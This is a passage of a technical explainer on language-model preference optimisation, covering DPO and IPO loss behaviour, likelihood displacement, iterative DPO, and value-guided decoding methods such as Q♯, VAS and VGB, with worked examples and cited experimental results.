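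Fitting a reward model perfectly to the same labels would also push its scores to infinity. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still limits how far PPO moves the policy from the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it skips the reward model, although stopping training early provides some of it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which changes what the policy maximises. In place of a Bradley-Terry reward it uses the probability that a response would beat one drawn from a fixed source, minus the usual KL penalty. This probability cannot exceed 1, so unanimous labels no longer imply an infinite reward. The loss for one pair is

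(log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2β))².

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a target difference in log-ratios and rises on either side of it. The table gives the probability of a correct answer at the exact minimum of each loss in the two-answer example.

| β | DPO, 73% of labels correct | DPO, all labels correct | IPO, 73% of labels correct | IPO, all labels correct |
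|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | >0.99 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

IPO restores the influence of β, but its optimum differs from DPO's even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, so the same β means something different in each method. IPO also does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, so it can represent circular preferences. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives both properties as reasons for basing one of its training methods on IPO.

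Neither loss guarantees that the policy will produce the preferred response more often than the rejected one. With unanimous labels and β at 0.5, IPO stops with the correct answer at a probability of 0.40, so the wrong answer remains more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, in general, a perfect IPO fit leaves a pair in the wrong order if the reference model's log-ratio is below −1/(2β). In this example, the log-ratio is ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39 and the threshold is −1.

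*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) raises a similar objection to DPO. A policy can improve on the reference model's ratio and still favour the response that people reject. The gradient also weakens as the policy approaches even odds. In the example, the weight on a correctly labelled pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.33 at p = 0.5, which slows training but does not stop it. According to the paper, maximising a learned reward under a KL penalty can also leave the rejected response favoured, but as the best trade-off between reward and divergence. At β = 1 with 73 per cent of labels correct, DPO's exact minimum is that same trade-off, at p = 0.40. The wrong ordering in that case comes from the strength of the penalty and a poor reference model, and a smaller β corrects it.

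### What the loss leaves open

If a model could give only two responses, the ratio of their probabilities would determine both. But a language model can produce a vast number of other responses, so the same DPO loss can result from very different probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the preferred response by 2 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. The margin is 0.5. If the preferred response instead loses 5 nats and the rejected one loses 10, the margin and the loss are the same, but nearly all the probability the two responses had has moved to other responses.

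Theorem 4.1 of Xu and colleagues uses this freedom to compare two sets of policies. The first contains every policy that results from fitting a reward model to a preference dataset and then exactly maximising the KL-regularised objective, as PPO is meant to do. The second contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same data. According to the theorem, the first set is a proper subset of the second.

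The first half of the proof follows from the derivation above. Every policy defines an implicit reward, and every reward defines an optimal policy, so the lowest DPO loss equals the lowest reward-model loss. The optimal policy for a best-fitting reward has that reward as its implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so it also minimises the DPO loss.

For the second half, Xu and colleagues need only one DPO solution that PPO could not reach. They take three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and a reference model that gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset has one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂. If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which reaches its minimum of zero when b = 0, for any positive a. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimises the loss, even though it puts 0.9 on a response that the reference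 model never gives. At the exact optimum of PPO's objective, y₃ keeps its reference probability of zero and y₁ has probability 1.

The theorem describes which solutions the DPO loss permits, but not how likely training is to find a bad one. If each of the three responses had a score that could be adjusted independently, a DPO update would raise the score of y₁, lower that of y₂ by the same amount and leave that of y₃ unchanged. Starting from this reference model, even a y₃ with a tiny positive probability would become less likely. Real networks share weights across responses, so an update for one pair can change the probability of other responses. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. In one case, DPO raised the probability of a response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses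 low.

PPO can also fail on unseen responses. It is protected in the counterexample only because the reference model gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero, whereas a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. Suppose that y₃ starts at 0.001, β is 0.1 and the reward model mistakenly scores y₃ one point above the others. The optimal policy multiplies y₃'s probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to theirs, which raises it to more than 95 per cent. PPO's practical advantage is that it samples from the current policy, so the KL penalty acts on the responses the policy has begun to produce.

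IPO leaves much the same freedom. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its minimum is unique when the comparisons come from the same range of responses as the reference model and the policy stays within that range. The second condition rules out y₃ by assumption. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that, on a finite set of pairs, IPO keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's ratio but does not keep each response's own probability close to its reference value.

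Collecting more pairs does not guarantee a good result, even when they cover all the relevant responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example with three responses, unlimited Bradley-Terry labels and a policy that cannot represent every set of probabilities. DPO must then compromise between comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. The expected reward rises with one mix of pairs and falls below its starting value with another. Under the same restriction, policy optimisation could still improve the reward by using an accurate, separately learned reward model.

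### When the preferred response loses probability

During DPO training, the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often both fall, with the rejected one falling faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It does little harm if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, but can be very harmful if the probability moves to responses with the opposite meaning.

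Their simplest experiment used a single prompt and one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. After initial supervised fine-tuning, they used DPO to train three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to prefer one token to another. They recorded the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

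The network converts the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, and the network scores a token by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the products. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. The subtraction cancels whatever the two tokens' lists have in common, so the direction of the step depends only on how they differ.

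In an invented example, each word is represented by two numbers, the first for negation and the second for emphasis: "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 3) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −2). If the hidden state moves by a tenth of that difference, the score of "No" changes by −0.4, that of "Never" by −0.9 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", which lowers the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

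For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), from the hidden states of the two responses. To test it, they ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss of probability.

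The most serious result came from training meant only to make models refuse unsafe prompts. The researchers had each model generate two responses to every prompt, labelled refusals as better than compliance and trained with DPO. The models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for over 70 per cent of the prompts. Training shifted probability away from these refusals and towards compliance. The refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT.

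Several groups counter displacement by adding a likelihood term to the loss:

L = L_DPO − α E[log π(y_w | x)],

where α sets the strength of the term. A policy can no longer do equally well by lowering both responses together. In the three-response counterexample, the policy that gives y₁ a probability of 0.1 pays an extra 2.3α, and the policy that gives it 1 pays nothing. The term also moves the optimum. In the two-answer example with 73 per cent of labels correct, it pulls the probability of a correct answer from 0.65 towards 0.73, because imitating the winners means reproducing how often each answer wins.

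The likelihood term prevented the fall in refusals in the safety experiment. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Razin and colleagues could keep up to 15 per cent of the pairs with similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again, so the filter works only when most of the data is discarded. Switching to IPO did not help, because displacement also occurred with its loss.

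Some loss of probability is normal, however. *From r to Q* shows that the average implicit reward over text from the reference model equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble the model's own text and must lose probability on average. In summarisation tests, the implicit rewards of preferred responses fell when DPO followed such fine-tuning and stayed above zero without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models without this fine-tuning.

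Later work has mostly confirmed the role of similarity. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the preferred response can lose probability when the two responses in a pair are similar, and shows a training run in which the preferred response's log probability rises slowly and then falls. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one gradient step on one pair made the preferred response and its paraphrases more likely but had almost no effect on the probability of unrelated text. This spillover could cause displacement when a step that makes one response less likely does the same to a similar response that is preferred in another pair.

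Proposed remedies still differ in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model, chosen so that the loss remains computable and doesn't drive both responses' probabilities to zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue. It argues that similar pairs can contain useful information even when a margin-based loss handles them badly. If so, the CHES filter loses that information by discarding such pairs. The paper's method instead looks for small changes to the weights that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

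### Iterative and online DPO

Basic DPO uses the same pairs from beginning to end, even after the policy has started producing quite different text. Iterative DPO collects new pairs as training proceeds:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model, an AI judge, a human or a checking program compares them, and the developers form pairs, for example from the best and the worst response.
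3. The DPO loss updates the policy on these pairs.
4. The updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

A round may cover thousands of prompts. Online DPO shortens each round to a batch or a few gradient steps, so the pairs stay close to on-policy. The loss is unchanged, but training now requires generating responses and usually an automatic source of labels, neither of which basic DPO needs. Online DPO still needs no critic.

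New samples can reveal the drift that Xu and colleagues describe. If a policy puts 0.9 on y₃ and 0.1 on y₁, two samples include both responses 18 per cent of the time, and y₃ can then be labelled as the worse one. Four samples include both 34 per cent of the time. Displacement can still occur with online sampling, because a model that has already learned a task tends to write similar responses. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the pairs that damaged refusals came from the model being trained.

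Developers must also decide whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest policy after each round. Replacing it weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the two-answer example with β at 0.5 and Bradley-Terry labels, the first round raises accuracy from 0.20 to 0.65. If the reference is replaced after each round, accuracy reaches 0.93 in the second round and 0.99 in the third. With exact optimisation, k rounds with replacement give the same policy as one round with β divided by k.

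Some iterative methods train on the same responses in every round. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes an algorithm that learns a preference model from labelled data and draws a fixed set of response pairs from the reference model. In each round, the preference model estimates how likely each response in a pair is to beat an opponent, which is a response from the current policy. The algorithm then refits the policy to the difference between these estimates, and finally returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. Changing the opponent matters when preferences are circular, because no single response then beats all the others. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly describes ordinary IPO as maximising a payoff against a fixed opponent, so the objective depends on where the comparison responses come from.

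### Log-ratios as token-level advantages

DPO compares whole responses, yet a language model assigns probabilities to single tokens. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum, with one term per token. *From r to Q* gives these terms a meaning. For the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective, every token a that follows a partial text s satisfies

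β log [π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the soft-optimal Q function and V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), summed over the vocabulary. The right-hand side is the token's advantage.

Suppose that the reference model in the running example first chooses between two methods with equal probability. Method A leads to a correct answer with probability 0.35 and method B with probability 0.05, so overall accuracy is still 0.2. With β at 0.5, V is 0.41 at the start, 0.59 after choosing A and 0.14 after choosing B. The optimal policy chooses A with probability 0.71, so the scaled log-ratio for A is 0.5 × ln(0.71/0.5) ≈ 0.18, which equals the rise in V from 0.41 to 0.59. For B it is −0.27. The choice of method therefore receives credit even though only complete answers have a reward. A correct answer then adds 0.41 after A or 0.86 after B, so its total implicit reward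 is 0.59 either way, as in the earlier calculation.

DPO would recover these token-level values from labels on complete responses if it had enough comparisons to determine every response's probability. With fewer comparisons, the values depend on how the network generalises. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated the effect with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. In a summary about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The implicit rewards fell at the two errors and changed little elsewhere. They picked this example by hand and call it qualitative.

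They also tested beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses and extends them in parallel. Under the advantage interpretation, searching for the most probable response from a DPO-trained model means searching for one with high learned reward. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which is typical of over-optimising an imperfect reward.

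Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, use the token-level values in training. They take the log-ratios of a DPO-trained model as token rewards and run DPO again with a different effective β for each token, so that the policy can move further from the reference model on some tokens than on others. They report gains of up to 6.2 points over ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark. The derivation relies on the simplifying assumption that the partial texts do not depend on the policy being trained.

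DPO is still policy-based, though these results blur the label. It updates the language model's own weights, and developers sample from the result directly, without a second network. But *From r to Q* proves that any language model's token scores form the soft-optimal Q function for some reward. This is true before DPO as well as after it, so it isn't enough to judge the model's quality. Quality depends on whether the implied reward matches people's preferences, which depends on the preference pairs and how the network generalises from them.

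The advantages can also steer a different model. In proxy tuning, developers fine-tune a small model and, for each possible next token, divide the tuned model's probability by the untuned model's. They raise this ratio to a chosen power and multiply a larger frozen model's probability by the result. If the small model was fine-tuned with DPO, the log of the ratio estimates an advantage, and the small model serves the same purpose as the value function in guided decoding.

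## How a learned value function steers a frozen model

In guided decoding, a separately trained network supplies the Q values that reweight the frozen model's next-token probabilities. The hard parts are deciding what that network should predict and training it to do so accurately.

### The optimum, one token at a time

The KL-regularised objective has an exact optimum over whole responses. The soft Bellman equations break that optimum down into single tokens. For a partial text s and a next token a, let r(s, a) be the reward for that token, which in most tasks is zero until the end, and let s′ be the text after adding a. Then

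Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β),

π_opt(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / exp(V(s)/β),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and V is zero once the text has ended. The third line is the rule for guided decoding.

The word "soft" refers to the second line. Without a KL penalty, V(s) would be the highest Q among the next tokens. With the penalty, it lies between that maximum and the average Q under the reference model. If two equally likely tokens have Q values of 1 and 0, V is 0.93 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10.

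The final rewards determine V before the last token, those values determine V one token earlier, and so on backwards. Solving the equations this way for a language model would mean starting from every possible ending, which is as infeasible as computing the normaliser Z directly.

### Why rollouts of the reference model are enough

Zhou and colleagues avoid the backward calculation because text generation is deterministic. Substituting the first equation into the second and exponentiating gives

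exp(V(s)/β) = E[exp(r(s, a)/β) · exp(V(s′)/β)],

where the average is over tokens a from the reference model. Since s′ is always s with a appended, the choice of a is the only source of randomness. The same equation applies to exp(V(s′)/β), and repeated substitution until the text ends leaves a single average over complete rollouts:

V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β) | s],

Q(s, a) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β) | s, a],

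where R is the total reward from that point on. This is Theorem 2.2 of the Q♯ paper, which credits the result to earlier work. It means that samples from the frozen reference model are enough to estimate the values of an optimal policy that nobody has trained.

In the running example, the reference model answers correctly 35 per cent of the time after choosing method A, and β is 0.5. Suppose it writes 20 rollouts from that point and 7 are correct. The average of exp(R/β) is (7 × 7.39 + 13 × 1)/20 ≈ 3.24, so V is 0.5 × ln 3.24 ≈ 0.59, which matches the earlier token-level calculation.

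The shortcut fails when something other than the model determines what comes next. Suppose a web search returns a useful page half the time, and the value is 1 after a useful page and 0 after a useless one. The correct Q for starting the search is the average, 0.5, because the model cannot choose the page. At β = 0.1 the rollout formula gives 0.93, as if the model could steer towards the useful page.

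### Two kinds of Q

Controlled Decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, 2023) and Value Augmented Sampling (VAS) use a simpler Q. VAS (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024, *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*) also multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(Q/β), but its Q is the reference model's plain expected reward, E_ref[R | s, a]. Zhou and colleagues, whose method competes with both, object that this is the wrong Q for the KL-regularised objective.

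The plain Q is the expected reward if the reference model writes the rest of the response unaided. During guided decoding, later tokens are guided too. The soft-optimal Q accounts for this guidance and subtracts its KL penalty. It is never below the plain Q, and when β is large, the gap is roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β. The two are equal when the reward after a token is certain.

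Guiding with the plain Q can come close to the optimum. In the running example, the plain Q is 0.35 for method A and 0.05 for method B. At β = 0.5, the guided model chooses A with probability 0.65, compared with 0.71 for the optimal policy. If the answer then follows in one step, overall accuracy is about 0.62 instead of 0.65.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the soft-optimal Q and the plain Q both rise with the reference model's chance of success, p, so they rank tokens in the same order. But the plain Q favours the better token too weakly when success is rare and too strongly when it is common. At β = 0.1, if one token has p = 0.02 and another has p = 0.01, the soft-optimal Q doubles the first token's odds against the second, while the plain Q raises them by only 11 per cent. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.5, the soft-optimal Q multiplies the odds by 1.8 and the plain Q multiplies them by 55.

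In Proposition 3.1, Han and colleagues state that the plain Q solves the problem of maximising expected reward under a limit on KL divergence. Their derivation starts from the correct identity that a policy's gain in reward over the reference model equals the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) along the policy's own responses, with both values taken from the reference model. They then optimise the token probabilities at one position in isolation, which ignores how an early token changes which later texts the policy reaches and how much it can gain there. The result is the best change to a single token when the reference model writes everything after it.

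The proposition is therefore exact for the last token and approximate before it. The approximation improves as β grows, because the two kinds of Q converge. Han and colleagues motivate VAS by assuming that the original model needs only a small change, which makes the plain Q a reasonable choice. Their derivation also limits the divergence separately at every partial text. That would call for a different β at each one, but the decoding formula uses the same β throughout.

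The plain Q has the advantage that it is an average, so values for different rewards can be added. A developer with separate value networks for conciseness and accuracy can take a weighted sum of their outputs to get the correct plain Q for the weighted reward, without training another network. Soft-optimal values cannot be combined this way. Suppose that after some token every response earns exactly one of two rewards, each worth 1 and earned half the time, and that each reward has a weight of 0.5. The combined reward is always 0.5, so the correct Q is 0.5, but at β = 0.1 the weighted sum of the two soft-optimal values is 0.93.

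### A tree with two branches

Zhou and colleagues give a small example where the plain Q fails badly. The first token leads to a left or a right branch. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the reference model's second token gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Assume the reference model chooses each branch with equal probability.

The plain Q is 0.1 for left and 0.05 for right, so it favours left at every β. The soft-optimal Q for left is also 0.1, because its reward is certain. For right it is β log(0.05 exp(1/β) + 0.95), which is 0.08 at β = 1 and 0.70 at β = 0.1. The soft-optimal Q favours right when β is below about 0.73, because a smaller β reduces the penalty for diverging from the frozen model to reach the reward of 1.

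At the second token both kinds of Q equal the actual reward, so both methods steer perfectly once they have gone right. The table covers the whole path.

| β | Q used | Chance of going left | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | 51% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1 | Soft-optimal | 50% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | Plain | 62% | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.32 |
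| 0.1 | Soft-optimal | 0.2% | 1.00 | 3.65 | 0.63 |
| Approaching 0 | Plain | 100% | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Approaching 0 | Soft-optimal | 0% | 1.00 | 3.69 | 1.00 |

When the penalty is strong, the choice of Q hardly matters. At β = 0.1, the plain Q achieves about half the optimal value of the objective. Weakening the penalty further lowers its reward from 0.44 towards 0.10, because the method puts more probability on the wrong branch.

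Zhou and colleagues also conclude from the tree that the plain Q ends up further from the reference model than the soft-optimal Q when p_L is much smaller than p_R, where p_L and p_R are the reference model's probabilities of starting left and right. They base this on their Theorem 4.2, in which the KL divergence approaches log(1/p_L) for the plain Q and log(1/p_R) for the soft-optimal Q as β approaches zero. The conclusion needs correcting because these limits count only the first token. Reaching the reward of 1 also requires a second token that the reference model picks one time in 20, which adds ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats to the KL divergence for the soft-optimal Q.

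The plain Q diverges more than the soft-optimal Q over the whole path only if p_L is below 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If p_L is 0.1, the theorem gives 2.3 nats for the plain Q and 0.1 for the soft-optimal Q, but the true totals are 2.3 and 3.1, so the soft-optimal Q diverges more. With equal starting probabilities, it diverges far more, as the table shows.

The case for the soft-optimal Q does not depend on that theorem. No policy earns a higher reward than the soft-optimal policy with the same divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, guiding with the plain Q gives a reward of 0.44 and a divergence of 1.16 nats. Guiding with the soft-optimal Q reaches the same divergence at a β of about 0.26 and gives a reward of 0.53. The same β can put the two methods at very different distances from the reference model, so a fair comparison matches their divergence.

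### How Q♯ learns the values

Q♯ trains a network to predict the distribution of rewards the reference model would get if it continued from a partial text and a candidate next token. When answers are either right or wrong, the network only has to predict the probability of success. For other rewards, it predicts a probability for each of several score ranges. The decoding software then averages exp(R/β) over the predicted distribution to get the token's multiplier. β is used only in this last step, so the same trained network works for any β.

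The training procedure runs in rounds:

1. The current guided policy starts a response and writes up to a randomly chosen switching point. In the first round there is no value network yet, so the reference model writes everything.
2. The reference model takes over and finishes the response.
3. A checker or reward model scores the response. The software stores the reward alongside every position after the switch.
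4. The network trains on all the data gathered so far, by maximum likelihood. It learns to give the observed rewards as high a probability as possible.
5. The updated network defines a new guided policy for the next round.

The switch serves two purposes. The reference model writes everything after it, so the reward that follows is a sample from the distribution that the network must learn. This isn't true for positions before the switch, because guided tokens followed them. Before the switch, guidance shapes the text, so the network trains on the partial texts that guided decoding will produce. A network trained only on the reference model's own text could be accurate on that text and still fail on the different text that guidance produces. DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm, handles the same problem by collecting data in the situations that the learner's own behaviour leads to.

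In the mathematics experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected 16 responses per question in each round and dropped questions whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. Performance stopped improving after two rounds. Because of the filter, Q♯, like GRPO, learns little from questions that the model almost never solves.

The data changes from round to round, but for any partial text, the correct prediction is always the frozen reference model's reward distribution. A PPO critic's target, by contrast, changes with every policy update and often depends partly on the critic's own estimates. Q♯ learns only from rewards that responses actually received, which makes it ordinary supervised learning. VAS also has a fixed target, but it trains on a mixture of final rewards and the network's own later predictions, using λ between 0.95 and 0.98.

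The soft-optimal Q is a fixed target, but it can still be hard to estimate. In *MAVIS*, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) accept the objection to the plain Q but point out that the soft-optimal Q depends on high-reward responses that the reference model seldom produces. On the right branch of the tree, a sample of 20 rollouts contains no success 36 per cent of the time. An estimate based on such a sample would put both kinds of Q at zero, an error of 0.05 for the plain Q but 0.70 for the soft-optimal Q at β = 0.1. The problem is worse for rewards without an upper limit, because a single unseen response could dominate the average.

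MAVIS instead learns the values of the current guided policy, rebuilds the guidance from them and repeats, which makes high-reward responses more common in its training data. In the tree example, the first round gives the plain Q. If the values include the KL penalty, the second round gives the right branch its correct soft-optimal value of 0.70, because guidance at the second token is already perfect.

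In general, each round with exact values makes one more token optimal, counting back from the end, so a long response could need many rounds. Carleton and colleagues prove that the policy improves steadily with exact values, but their proof assumes endless episodes and discounted rewards, unlike text generation. Their method also reintroduces a moving target, although it moves only between rounds.

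### Scoring the vocabulary or scoring candidates

A value network can have one output for every token in the vocabulary, so that a single pass over the partial text gives all the Q values. Alternatively, it can read the partial text with one candidate token added and return a single number. The second design works because adding a given token always produces the same longer text, so the token's Q value is the value of that text. Without a shortcut, this design needs one pass for every token in the vocabulary, or tens of thousands of passes for each token of the response.

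Han and colleagues tried the first design, which needs less compute, on a summarisation task. Their network had 32,000 outputs, most of them for tokens that the reference model almost never produces. These outputs received so little training that their values were close to arbitrary. Multiplying by exp(Q/β) then magnifies the errors.

Several of their results suggest that rare tokens are the cause. Restricting guidance to the most likely tokens helped considerably. The exact limit made little difference up to about 2,000 tokens, but results were worse beyond that. Training targets that averaged over the whole vocabulary did worse than targets based on the sampled token alone. They also tried a network that predicts one value for the partial text and adds a correction for each token. The corrections start at zero, so a rare token keeps the value predicted for the partial text. This network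 did better than the simple design, and training its two parts separately did better still, but neither version matched a network that scores candidates one at a time.

VAS therefore scores only the k most likely tokens under the reference model and gives every other token the average of those k values. Suppose two candidates have reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and values of 1.0 and 0.2, and the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.2. At β = 0.5, the first candidate's probability rises to 0.77, the second's falls to 0.09, and the total for the remaining tokens falls to 0.14.

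When Han and colleagues left the remaining tokens unadjusted, results were considerably worse. Leaving a token unadjusted in effect gives it a value of zero, which is an arbitrary point on a reward model's scale. In the example, subtracting 3 from every reward would raise the unadjusted tokens' share from 0.05 to 0.95. The averaging rule gives the same probabilities with or without the shift.

Q♯ scores only the 20 most likely tokens, which worked about as well in preliminary tests as scoring the whole vocabulary. It feeds all 20 to the network together and restricts attention so that each candidate can draw on the partial text but not on the other candidates. One pass then gives the same 20 values as separate passes would.

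Zhou and colleagues tested these choices on held-out problems from GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The table shows the percentage solved in one attempt. The reference model was Llama 3 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 8B for MATH.

| Positions used in training | What the network scores | Training loss | Rounds | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The switching point only | Single candidates | Likelihood | 1 | 80.5 | 64.5 |
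| All after the switch | Whole vocabulary | Likelihood | 1 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| All after the switch | Single candidates | Squared error | 1 | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| All after the switch | Single candidates | Likelihood | 1 | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| All after the switch | Single candidates | Likelihood | 2 | 83.5 | 68.5 |

Training on every position after the switch helped most, adding 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH. Positions within one response are not independent examples, because they share the same final reward, but the benefit of the extra data outweighed this. Scoring single candidates gained about a point over scoring the whole vocabulary, which agrees with the VAS results, and a second round added a little over a point. Each validation set has about 750 problems, so a one-point difference is seven or eight problems and could be chance.

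The likelihood loss beat squared error by 0.9 and 2.0 points. With rewards of 0 or 1, predicting the true probability of success minimizes both losses, but the likelihood loss penalizes errors at low probabilities more heavily. Predicting 0.01 when the truth is 0.02 gives the same squared error as predicting 0.51 when the truth is 0.50, but the likelihood loss penalizes the first error about 20 times as much. The soft-optimal Q needs this extra accuracy at low probabilities because, at small β, it depends on the ratio between two tokens' chances of success.

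### How value errors compound

Better value estimates lead to better guidance. Han and colleagues compared three value networks and found that as the error on held-out data fell from 0.852 to 0.676, the guided model's reward rose from 0.287 to 0.411. Even a small error can matter in a long response because guided decoding uses the network at every token.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a three-letter alphabet. The reference model picks *a*, *b* or *c* at random at each position, and a response is valid only if it contains no *c*. The ideal guided model would therefore choose *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the value network overestimates exp(Q/β) by 10 per cent whenever the latest letter is *a*, and is otherwise accurate. At β = 0.1, that is an error of only about 0.01 in Q.

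Guided decoding then picks a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. In a response of 100 letters, this adds about 2.4 extra a's, which is hard to notice against a normal variation of 5. In a response of 10,000 letters, it adds about 240 against a normal variation of 50, so nearly every response has more a's than almost any response from the ideal model. Each response is still valid, but the range of responses is distorted. In general, the distance between the actual and ideal distributions grows with the error times the square root of the length, until the two barely overlap.

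In the second example, the network's values are correct but arrive one token late. Each token is 0 or 1, the reference model chooses at random, and the reward is the proportion of 1s. With β set to one divided by the length, the optimal policy picks 1 with probability 0.73. The delayed value is the same for both candidate tokens, so guidance has no effect. The objective stays at 0.50 at any length, compared with 0.62 for the optimal policy. Such delays are plausible in practice, since a mistake in a proof may only become visible a line later.

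Errors accumulate like this because a trained network's values need not be consistent with each other. Under the soft Bellman equations, the value of a partial text determines a particular average of the values one token later, but separate predictions can violate this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the errors do not grow with length if the values are exactly right for some reward, even if that reward is slightly wrong. The log-ratios between a language model and its reference model always have this property, because every language model is optimal for some implied reward. This may explain why values taken from log-ratios, as in the DPO work, have sometimes guided models better than explicitly trained values, although log-ratio values may be harder to learn.

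### Backtracking and selective guidance

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a remedy, VGB, that lets the decoder either add a token or remove the last one at each step. The weight for adding a token is its reference probability times the estimated exp(Q/β) of the resulting text, as in ordinary guided decoding. The weight for removing the last token is the estimated exp(Q/β) of the current text. Half the time, the decoder leaves the text unchanged, which the mathematics of random walks requires. Otherwise, it chooses a move at random in proportion to these weights.

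In the example with delayed values, the estimate cannot help the decoder choose a good token, but it can reveal a bad one a step later. When the decoder moves, it deletes a final 0 about 65 per cent of the time and a final 1 only about 41 per cent of the time, so good tokens last longer.

The weights make the decoder cross each link between a shorter and a longer text equally often in both directions in the long run. How often it visits a complete response then depends only on that response's reference probability and its final score. If the final score is exact, errors in the intermediate values affect how long the decoder takes but not the distribution it eventually samples from.

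Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for the case where every intermediate estimate of exp(Q/β) is within a constant factor of the true value. The method is slower than ordinary guided decoding, which takes one step per token. Even with perfect value estimates, the decoder moves backwards half the time, so the number of steps grows at least quadratically with the length of the text.

If the estimates are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker. The method still gives most good responses a reasonable share of their ideal probability, so sampling several responses and keeping the best can find one of them. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that a small mean squared error in Q is not enough for any efficient method to succeed in general. Ordinary regression minimises this error, so good training results alone do not ensure that the guarantee holds.

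The experiments are small. On the three-letter task with a trained value network, VGB came closer to the ideal distribution than ordinary guidance did, and its lead grew with length. In another experiment, a half-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a simple Python function. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92 to 70, with standard errors of 7 and 8, and made little difference to the variety of the tests. The experimental version stops at the first complete response to save time, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

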